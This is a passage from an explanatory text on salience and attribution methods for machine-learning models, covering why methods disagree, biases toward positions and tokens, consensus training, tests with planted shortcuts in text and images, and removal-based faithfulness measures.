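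The same lists can help explain a puzzling error by showing which training texts have similar maps. The model labelled the harmless comment "fine with me . ck" toxic, and "ck" was its most salient token. Similar maps came from toxic comments in which punctuation split a swear word before those two letters. Ebert and colleagues found a likely reason for 22 of 28 surprising errors this way, and for 20 when they used word statistics instead of salience. They acknowledge that judging these reasons is subjective and that the difference may not be significant.

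The clusters depend on which salience method is used. With integrated gradients, clustering did poorly at finding the rating reviews. The lists also ignore word order and position, so "not good, just long" and "good, not just long" look the same if their tokens have the same scores. If a model relied on the length of a review, or on whether a word came first or last, the clusters might not show this.

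## How often methods disagree, and why

When two maps explain the same class in the same units, any remaining differences come from the methods themselves. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured these differences in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, of whom 21 (84%) had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable, so the paper's measures exclude them.

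### Measuring agreement

Suppose the three largest scores, ignoring sign, belong in order to "great", "not" and "film" in map A, and to "not", "great" and "plot" in map B. Both maps give "great" a positive score, but "not" is negative in A and positive in B. Krishna and colleagues rank features this way, which removes one possible source of the conflict over "eastwood". They then count matches among the top k features and divide by k, which is 3 here.

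| Measure | Words that count as a match | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | In both top threes ("great", "not") | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | In both, at the same rank (none) | 0 |
| Sign agreement | In both, with the same sign ("great") | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | In both, with the same rank and sign (none) | 0 |

Two other measures compare whole rankings. Suppose the review has five words, ranked "great, not, film, plot, the" in A and "not, great, plot, film, the" in B. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a word's two ranks and n is the number of words. Four words move by one place, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of word pairs that both maps put in the same order, which here is 8 of 10, or 0.8. The same two maps therefore score 0 or 0.8, depending on the measure.

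The agreement expected by chance also differs between measures. Feature agreement, the fraction of the top k features that two rankings share, averages k/n for random rankings of n features. With five words and a top three that is 0.6, so a feature agreement of 2/3 is hardly better than chance. For random rankings, rank agreement averages only 1/n and rank correlation averages zero.

### Results for tables, text and images

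Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. One of their models for tabular data was a neural network that used seven features to predict a defendant's rating by COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs agreed poorly. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative on some defendants. Feature agreement, the fraction of top features that two methods share, looked better, but it used the top five of seven features, where even random rankings average 0.71.

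Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features, and stronger still on text, where the model was an LSTM that sorted news sentences into four topics. For the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1, compared with about 0.02 expected by chance. The gradient methods correlated fairly well with one another. LIME's rank correlations with other methods were 0.4 to 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's were 0.2 to 0.4.

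In the image results, which came from the convolutional network ResNet-18, agreement varied widely. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored superpixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored units affects agreement. That is plausible, but the two comparisons also used different methods, so they can't separate the two effects.

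These models are small and date from before 2022, so the figures may not hold for current models. The figures also depend on which two methods are compared, so any single figure for how often methods disagree is rather uninformative.

### How people chose between maps

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of maps for the COMPAS network. When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose either map or say that it depended. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that included it, and gradient times input in 7.0%.

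Their reasons for choosing a method mostly had little to do with the model. In 33% of cases they preferred a method for its theory or publication date, and in 23% because they thought LIME and SHAP suited tabular data. In another 32% they judged plausibility, choosing the map that fitted their intuition. Choosing this way is risky when looking for a bug, because people are most likely to reject the map that reveals an unexpected cue.

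Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two proposed measuring faithfulness.

### Different questions

Some of the disagreement is harmless. On tabular data, the gradient methods split into those that measure sensitivity (the gradient and SmoothGrad) and those that measure contribution (gradient times input and integrated gradients). Sarpong and Commey write that it would be strange if the plain gradient and Kernel SHAP agreed, because they compute different quantities.

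Even two methods with the same name can give different scores. Suppose a model returns f = x₁, and in the training data x₂ always equals x₁. Both features are 1 in this input and average 0 in the data. If the software fills in a missing feature without using the other's value, x₁ gets a Shapley value of 1 and x₂ gets 0. If it infers the missing feature from the other, either feature is enough to determine the output, so each gets 0.5. The first version credits only the feature the model uses, while the second also credits a feature that carries the same information.

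Sarpong and Commey say that anyone reporting a disagreement should match the target score and the units, compare the methods' baselines and how they treat missing parts, and estimate each method's own error by rerunning it with more samples or steps. Krishna and colleagues largely followed the last recommendation by increasing the number of samples until the scores settled. For text they stopped at 500 altered copies, a tenth of LIME's default, so some sampling noise may remain.

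### Different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) give a more general account in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. They show that eight common methods all replace the model with a linear one that approximates it on altered copies of the input. The methods differ in which copies they use (the "neighbourhood") and in whether the linear model has to match the original model's outputs or its gradients.

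| Method | Altered copies of the input | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly small noise added | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added | Gradients |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Gaussian noise added | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | Scaled by a factor just below 1 | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Scaled by any factor from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
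| Occlusion | One part removed at a time | Outputs |
| LIME | Random parts removed, near copies count more | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Random parts removed, Shapley weights | Outputs |

Shrinking the noise turns SmoothGrad into the gradient, and shrinking the range of factors turns integrated gradients into gradient times input. These are the two pairs of methods that agreed on tabular data.

The earlier saturation example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, shows why the neighbourhood matters. Near x = 2, the flat line y = 1 matches f exactly and gives x no importance, but at x = 0 it is off by 1. The line y = 0.25 + 0.5x stays within 0.25 of f between 0 and 2, but it is off by 0.25 at x = 2.

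Han and colleagues prove that no choice avoids this problem. Let D be the smallest worst-case error that a linear imitation can achieve over all inputs. However accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least D. In the example, D is 0.25 if x ranges from 0 to 2. No method can therefore be called the best until the user has said which changes to the input are of interest.

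If the model is linear, D is zero and the theorem implies nothing. Two maps can still differ, as sensitivities and contributions did for f = 3a + b. For continuous inputs, Han and colleagues recommend methods that return the weights, because the weights reproduce the model everywhere. That criterion suits someone who wants sensitivities, but not someone who wants contributions.

The choice of neighbourhood also affects which methods do best in tests. On a neural network that predicts life expectancy, SmoothGrad and the gradient were best at identifying unimportant features when the test added noise to those features, while the other methods were best when the test set them to zero.

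The account can't explain why maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and some other methods differ from the rest, because these methods don't fit a linear model to any neighbourhood.

### Preferences for positions and token types

A method may also favour certain positions or kinds of token regardless of what the model has learned. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested for this in *Explanation Bias is a Product* by training models on random sequences of 20 tokens, for example only full stops and commas, with random labels. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a successor from 2024, ten times each. The models had nothing to learn and, as expected, performed at chance level.

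Kamp and colleagues then recorded which token each of six methods scored highest in 1,000 test texts. An unbiased method should pick every position equally often and, over many texts, every token type equally often. They measured the departure from this even spread with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The table shows position bias on the texts of full stops and commas, and token bias on texts in which different punctuation marks appeared once each in random order.

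| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token, BERT | Token, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients, not multiplied by the input | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, multiplied by the input | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

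The gradient was the most biased method in all four columns. On ModernBERT, it strongly favoured the first token of the text. Across three kinds of text and six methods, ModernBERT, the newer model, had lower position bias than BERT in 13 of 18 cases but higher token bias in 15.

It is harder to tell whether the biases come from the model or the methods. The output of a model trained on random labels may really be more sensitive to the first token, in which case the gradient correctly measures a quirk of the model. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mixes the two sources, but they argue that the methods must account for some of the bias because they show different biases on the same model. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a model's output can be sensitive to one token while another contributes more to it, so a method that measures sensitivity and one that measures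 contribution could differ without either being wrong.

The biases were also much smaller on a task the models had learned. For this task, Kamp and colleagues joined three sentences that all described a cause and its effect, in every order, and checked which sentence contained the top token. BERT's maps slightly favoured the last sentence. ModernBERT's biases were at most 0.11, although a test with three positions is not directly comparable to one with 20. A top score on a first token or a full stop is therefore most suspect when the model's prediction is uncertain or the input contains little useful information.

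### Whether agreement is evidence

Kamp and colleagues found some support for siding with the majority when methods disagree. On the artificial texts, the method whose choice of positions differed most from the others was also the most biased in all six combinations of model and dataset. For token types, this held in four of the six. An outlier is therefore a reason for suspicion, at least in this setting, but methods close to the others weren't reliably the least biased.

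Agreement between methods doesn't show that they are correct, partly because related methods can share an error. In the saturation example, the gradient and gradient times input both give x a score of zero, missing its contribution. A majority vote among these two methods and integrated gradients would therefore give the wrong result. Correct methods can also differ, as occlusion and Shapley values did for "not bad", so disagreement doesn't show that either method is wrong.

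Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared agreement with measured effects. They scored features inside GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, instead of words. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a long list of features of which few are active at once, supplied the features. The experiment had four steps:

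1. Train a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from 116 of these features whether a film review is positive.
2. Score the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input, using the probe's logit as the target score, and average the scores over 2,000 reviews.
3. Increase each feature inside GPT-2 and record the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".
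4. Correlate the scores with these changes.

The three methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were lower, at 0.28 for SHAP and integrated gradients and 0.20 for gradient times input. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were between −0.16 and −0.03, and none was distinguishable from zero. So although the methods agreed with one another, their scores were a poor guide to what the features do in GPT-2 and did not show whether a feature makes "wonderful" more or less likely.

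Xie and Al-Moubayed also used a linear probe, for which the three methods agreed perfectly. This agreement isn't evidence, because with the same baseline all three formulas reduce to a feature's weight times its distance from the baseline.

The linear probe also suggests why the direction results were so poor. The baseline was the average of 100 reviews, so differences from it nearly cancel when averaged over 2,000 similar reviews. The sign of the remainder depends largely on which reviews were in the samples. SHAP scores for single reviews avoid this cancellation, but among active features their correlation with the direction of the effects was still weak, at 0.09 for the neural probe and 0.14 for the linear one.

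These figures don't carry over directly to words and pixels. The scores explained the probe, while the effects were changes in GPT-2. A feature can help the probe classify reviews even if GPT-2 makes little use of it when predicting the next word, so perfect scores for the probe could still correlate poorly with the effects. An ordinary salience map avoids this mismatch because it explains the same model that a user would test by editing the input. The study also covers only one small model, one layer and one task.

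The counterexample does carry over. Three methods can agree well on a ranking that is a poor guide to the effects a user cares about, and their agreement doesn't reveal the problem. The equivalent check for text is to edit the words that the maps agree on and see whether the output changes.

### Training for agreement

Some researchers treat disagreement as a fault to remove from the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, add a penalty during training:

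loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

The disagreement term falls as the gradient and integrated gradients become more correlated in their scores and rankings. The developer chooses λ, between 0 and 1, to set the weight of agreement relative to accuracy.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each. On California housing data, a λ of 0.5 raised pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and integrated gradients from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in training, rose from 56% to 79%. On an electricity dataset, the models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy and still outperformed a linear model.

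Models trained for agreement might produce uninformative maps that happen to match. To check, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features with no predictive value. On the electricity data, at least one of these appeared in LIME's top five features for 11.8% of inputs after ordinary training and 9.1% after training for agreement. Random scores would have put one there over 98% of the time. The maps are therefore better than random at excluding useless features, but this test doesn't show that they rank the useful ones correctly.

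The approach could help because integrated gradients can match the gradient at the end of its path if the gradient barely changes along the way. A model with that property has less saturation, and a single gradient describes it better. The trained models did become more nearly linear, but making models more linear with weight decay instead hardly improved agreement.

Consensus training is therefore an option for developers who can still choose which model to deploy. It can't explain an existing model, because it replaces that model with another. It also makes agreement between methods less useful as a check, since the model has been optimised to produce it. The experiments don't cover text or images, which have far more features.

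### Averaging maps

Another response is to leave the model alone and combine the maps. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite earlier work that built new scores from several methods and improved their stability and pairwise agreement. The statistical case for averaging is that independent errors partly cancel. If n maps estimate the same quantity with errors of variance σ², and any two errors have correlation r, the variance of the average is

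σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Averaging four maps with independent errors reduces the error variance from σ² to 0.25σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.7σ², and averaging more maps cannot bring it below 0.6σ². At a saturated point, averaging the gradient with gradient times input would therefore help very little.

Maps that are averaged must also estimate the same quantity. In the example f = 3a + b, dividing each map by its total gives sensitivities of 0.75 for a and 0.25 for b, and contributions of 0 and 1. Averaging the two maps gives 0.375 and 0.625, which are neither sensitivities nor contributions. Averaging is much easier to justify within one method, for example over several LIME runs with different random seeds, where the maps differ only by chance.

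## Tests in which the important features are known

Comparing salience maps can't show which one is right, because nobody knows what an ordinary trained model relied on. Some researchers therefore train a model on data containing an artificial cue, such as a made-up word that appears only in positive reviews. If the model turns out to use the cue, a faithful map should give it a high score.

Such a cue is a shortcut, a simple pattern that predicts the label in the training data and that the model uses instead of the intended evidence. Shortcuts also arise by accident. For example, BERT classifiers trained on film reviews learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" and make little use of the rest of the text.

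### Planting a shortcut in text

Bastings and colleagues developed a protocol for text classifiers in 2021. They added new tokens to the vocabulary, which they wrote as #0, #1 and "contoken", and used them in three kinds of shortcut:

| Shortcut | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1 | "a dull #0 film" has label 0 |
| Token in context | The same, but only if "contoken" is also present | "a contoken dull #0 film" has label 0 |
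| Ordered pair | Both tokens are present, and the first one gives the label | "a #1 dull #0 film" has label 1 |

The two-token shortcuts imitate "3 out of 10", where neither number means much alone and the order matters. The protocol works as follows:

1. Sample texts from a real dataset, insert the shortcut tokens at random positions, and set each label by the rule, regardless of what the text means. Add these texts to the original data, which makes the dataset 20% larger.
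2. For the two-token shortcuts, also insert one of the tokens alone into some of the original texts without changing their labels, so that one token isn't enough to predict the label.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Verify that the first model uses the shortcut.
5. Compute salience maps for a synthetic test set, in which every text contains the shortcut, and record where the shortcut tokens rank.

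Bastings and colleagues applied all three shortcuts to three datasets. SST2 contains film-review texts of about 20 tokens, and IMDb contains reviews about ten times as long. The third dataset contains Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older recurrent network, on each of the nine combinations of shortcut and dataset.

The verification has two parts. The model trained on the mixed data should classify almost every text in the synthetic test set correctly, and its lowest accuracy was 99.7% for BERT and 99.8% for the LSTM. The model trained on the original data should do no better than chance on the same texts, and its accuracy was 50%. The ordinary words therefore don't predict the labels, so the first model must have used the planted tokens. The first model also still works as a normal classifier, since its accuracy on the original test data fell by at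 most 0.6 percentage points on average.

These checks are weaker for the token in context. Every text in the synthetic test set contains "contoken", so a model that used only #0 or #1 would also classify every text correctly. Step 2 discourages this, but neither check tests for it. If a model did not use "contoken", a faithful map would leave it out and lose half its score.

Precision at k is the fraction of the k highest-scored tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of shortcut tokens. Mean rank is how far down the ranking a user has to go, on average, to find all the shortcut tokens. If the shortcut tokens are #0 and #1 and a map ranks the tokens "#0, dull, film, #1", the precision at 2 is 0.5 and the rank is 4.

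### What the text maps found

The first table gives precision for BERT. Integrated gradients used logits and 100 steps, and LIME used 3,000 samples and replaced words with the unknown token.

| Method | SST2 single | SST2 context | SST2 pair | IMDb single | IMDb context | IMDb pair | Toxicity single | Toxicity context | Toxicity pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1 or L2) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
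| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
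| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The second table gives the same results for the LSTM.

| Method | SST2 single | SST2 context | SST2 pair | IMDb single | IMDb context | IMDb pair | Toxicity single | Toxicity context | Toxicity pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
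| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Gradient norm was the best method on BERT and often the worst of these on the LSTM. Its precision on the LSTM was near 0.5 for all six two-token shortcuts, as it would be if the map usually found only one of the two tokens. Its precision for single tokens in toxic comments was only 0.37, but the token's mean rank was 2, so it was usually close to the top.

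Taking the mean of the gradient instead of its norm reduced precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why an earlier study that used the mean found single-token shortcuts in only 12–13% of cases.

The ranks suggest that gradient times input often gave the planted token a large score with the wrong sign. On SST2 with a single token, the method ranked the token first in 29% of texts, yet the mean rank was 17. The token's average rank in the other 71% was therefore about (17 − 0.29)/0.71 ≈ 23.5, which is at or near the bottom of such short texts. Tokens are ranked from the most positive score to the most negative, so the planted token probably had a strongly negative score in those texts. A user who ranked tokens by absolute score would find it more often than the table implies, but would think it counted against the label. Gradient norm has an advantage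 in this test because its scores have no sign to get wrong.

For integrated gradients on BERT, the baseline mattered far more than the number of steps. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients had the same precision as gradient times input on all nine datasets. This is surprising because the two methods generally give different scores, as they did on the LSTM. The mask baseline was better on most datasets, but only with logits. Using probabilities instead lowered its precision on single tokens in toxic comments from 0.69 to 0.27.

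LIME improved greatly between 100 and 1,000 samples and hardly at all after that:

| Samples | BERT, IMDb pair | BERT, toxicity single | LSTM, toxicity context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 3,000 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

On SST2 with the token in context, replacing words with BERT's mask token instead of its unknown token lowered LIME's precision from 0.88 to 0.62. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because BERT's training on the task data included the unknown token but not the mask token.

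"Will You Find These Shortcuts?" concludes that a method's success on one model or shortcut doesn't guarantee success on another. On the LSTM, gradient times input always found the important token when the shortcut was a single token, but its precision was only 0.35 for the token-in-context shortcut on IMDb, where its mean rank of 212 was worse than the 161 for random scores. The paper recommends the L2 norm for BERT users who suspect that the shortcut is a simple combination of tokens. It suggests that the L2 norm may succeed because BERT's residual connections make the gradient less noisy, but doesn't test this.

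The experiments cover two-class tasks in English. They leave out shortcuts based on grammar or on overlap between texts, which would be hard to detect from a few highlighted words. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

### Known evidence in images

A planted object covers many pixels, and it's hard to say exactly what score they should get. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, therefore compared scores between models. They cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them into pictures of scenes such as bedrooms and corn fields. With ten kinds of object in ten kinds of scene, they made 100,000 images. They then trained one ResNet-50 network to name the object and another to name the scene, and checked what each relied on:

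| Test images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

The object is essential to the first network and slightly harmful to the second, so a faithful salience map should give it a much higher score for the first. Of the salience methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest contrast between the two.

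A finer test varied how useful a pasted dog was. When only the bamboo forests contained a dog, removing it lowered accuracy on those images from 97% to 78%. When every scene contained one, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog fell closely in line with its usefulness. Guided backpropagation drew the dog's edges every time, even when the dog barely affected accuracy.

Yang and Kim also checked whether maps for the scene network gave the object a lower score than the scenery it covered. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed most often. But the plain gradient showed little contrast between the two networks, so its ranking depends on the measure.

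In a third test, Yang and Kim added a dog-shaped patch and adjusted its pixels until the network's output was almost the same with and without it. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient scored the patch much higher than the original scenery in over 80% of images. Yang and Kim count this as an error and suspect that multiplying by the input causes it. But an unchanged output shows only that the patch has the same overall effect as the scenery it replaced. Compared with a black baseline, both may contribute a great deal, possibly through different pixels.

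*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) lets researchers measure the importance of several parts of one object. Its dataset contains computer-drawn birds of 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail. The software can redraw any bird without one of these parts. The test treats the resulting fall in the logit of the bird's species as the part's true importance, and correlates it with the total salience inside the part.

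Removing parts of ordinary photographs creates images unlike those the model was trained on. To avoid this, Hesse and colleagues included birds with missing parts in the 50,000 training images and labelled each of these birds with every species it could still be.

This "true" importance is an occlusion score, so it can miss repeated evidence, such as a beak and a tail that are each enough to identify the bird. A second test uses sets of parts sufficient to identify the species. If the beak and tail form such a set and the map marks the beak and wings, the map scores 1/2. When several sets are sufficient, the test scores the map against the one it matches best, because the network may have used any of them.

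### Cues the user does not suspect

A developer inspecting a new model may not know where the evidence is, as the researchers did in these tests. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) examined whether maps help people notice a shortcut. They trained a small convolutional network to distinguish birds from dogs, using images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy.

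The researchers compared 15 kinds of map with a mask of the background, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. Most scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. The scores rose to between 0.78 and 0.98 with a second mask, which was weighted by each method's own map of the empty background. A high score on this mask therefore partly reflects how consistent a method is with itself.

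In one study, 54 people saw a dog classifier's predictions and salience maps and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. For a normal model, the median rating was 4 with plain gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a model that relied on the background, the medians were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the second model's maps didn't highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it.

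Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, later distinguished suspected cues from unsuspected ones. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To check whether a model used the cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They classified the model as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these images moved to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

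The table gives structural similarities for the hand X-rays. The researchers' rule of thumb is that 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image: map of the model that uses the tag, against a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged image: map of the normal model, against the same mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
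| Untagged image: maps of the two models, against each other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blurred background: map of the model that uses the blur, against a mask of the blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the model used it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's structural similarity to the mask was slightly higher for the normal model (0.76) than for the model that relied on the tag (0.71). Structural similarity also rises when a map is dark where the mask is dark, so these scores don't measure exactly how bright the tag was. Still, a highlighted tag is poor evidence of a shortcut. A more direct test is to add the tag to other images and see whether the predictions change, as the researchers did to verify their models.

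The maps were much worse at revealing the blur, even though the test assumed that the user knew about it. But it is uncertain how badly they failed, because another table in the paper's appendix gives similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for a hand X-ray model trained on the blur.

The third row of the table represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. The researchers conclude that the maps give no clear warning in this case. This conclusion is most convincing for guided backpropagation, whose maps for the two models were very similar. The other methods' maps did differ, but a developer normally has only one model and so can't make that comparison. No method could have marked the tag itself, because a map can highlight only what is in the image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may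 be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations.

The 2022 work also included a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They again rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend a dog classifier, and the researchers warned only some of them to watch for spurious cues. For the model with a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned. The maps made people less willing to recommend the model but didn't lead them to reject it. The median fell to 2 only among warned participants who used TCAV, a method that measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user chooses.

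Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend using salience maps to follow up a suspicion that a model relies on a visible cue. The user should compute maps for images that contain the cue and for the class the cue is thought to indicate.

### Whether results carry over to natural cues

A method that finds a planted shortcut every time could still miss a natural one. The planted token #0 never occurs in ordinary text and predicts the label perfectly wherever its rule applies, whereas an actor's name may predict the label only slightly and may appear alongside real evidence.

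The film ratings suggest this is a real problem. Gradient norm found at least 87% of the planted tokens in BERT models, but Ebert and colleagues' rating cluster, which also used gradient norm, missed half of the reviews that had a rating. The two results aren't directly comparable, because nobody verified that the model relied on the rating in each of those reviews.

The removal tests that Jantsch and colleagues ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct support the same conclusion. Several methods were competitive with their own method when the answer lay in a single stretch of text, but not on film reviews, where the sentiment is spread over many words. A method that does well when the evidence is in one place may therefore do badly when it is scattered.

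Yang and Kim acknowledge that success on their images doesn't guarantee success on natural ones, but argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. This is a good reason to take failures more seriously than successes, but it has two limits. First, a planted cue can be harder for some methods than a natural one. For example, a perfect cue may make the model extremely confident, and the resulting saturation would hurt methods that use a single gradient. Second, a failure is evidence against the method only on that type of model. Someone who saw only the LSTM results would have ruled out gradient norm, which was the best method on BERT.

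These planted-cue experiments used models that are small by current standards, and much of the recent work on large language models uses removal tests instead. For example, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods on six models and seven prompts by deleting or altering highly scored tokens. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method's score in such tests can improve merely because the altered text retains more information. Planted-cue tests avoid this problem. Walker and Ewetz's maths problems from 2025 are closer to a planted-cue test because they contain sentences known to be irrelevant, but nobody trained the models to use a particular sentence.

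A developer could apply the shortcut protocol to a current open-weight model by fine-tuning one copy on data with a planted cue and another on the original data. The test would show which methods find the cue in the first copy, but the developer would have to assume that those methods work equally well on the model in use. The BERT and LSTM experiments took 35 hours in total on Google's TPU chips, and a larger model would need much more computing time.

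## Tests in which the important features are unknown

An ordinary model has no planted cue, so researchers test a salience map indirectly. They can remove the parts of the input that the map highlights and see whether the output changes, or scramble the model's weights and see whether the map changes.

### Removing what the map highlights

Let x be the full input, r the highlighted tokens (for example the top 20%) and f the target score. Two common measures are:

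comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means the prediction depends on the highlighted tokens. Low sufficiency means those tokens are nearly enough to produce the prediction on their own, so a lower score is better. According to *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), the ERASER benchmark of 2020 made both measures standard for text.

Suppose a classifier labels a review with probability 0.90, and removing the two tokens the salience map ranks highest lowers this to 0.40. The map's comprehensiveness is the drop, 0.50. If removing two random tokens lowers the probability to 0.45, random choice scores 0.45, and the map beats chance by only 0.05.

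The two measures can also disagree. In the earlier review where either "great" or "wonderful" is enough, a map that marks only "great" has zero comprehensiveness but excellent sufficiency. When a map highlights a single token, comprehensiveness is that token's occlusion score, so no method can score higher than occlusion on this measure.

Deletion and insertion curves avoid having to choose how many parts to highlight. For a deletion curve, the software removes parts in order from the highest score to the lowest and records the output after each step. A good map makes the output fall early, so a small area under the curve is better. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the parts in the same order, so a large area is better. Here are the deletion curves of two maps for an image with four patches:

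| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With straight lines between the points and the horizontal axis scaled from 0 to 1, the area under the curve is 0.375 for A and 0.575 for B, so A, with the smaller area, is better. Some papers instead report the area over the curve, which is the sum of the drops from the starting value divided by the number of points. This gives 0.50 for A and 0.34 for B, and a higher number is better.

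Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined how reliable such measures are in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using a small convolutional network and tiny photographs. They found that details such as whether pixels are replaced with the dataset's average colour or with random colours can significantly affect the results. The measures were also unreliable for individual maps, and they did not all seem to measure the same property. A method with a good average score may therefore still give a poor map for a particular image.

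### Damage or lost evidence

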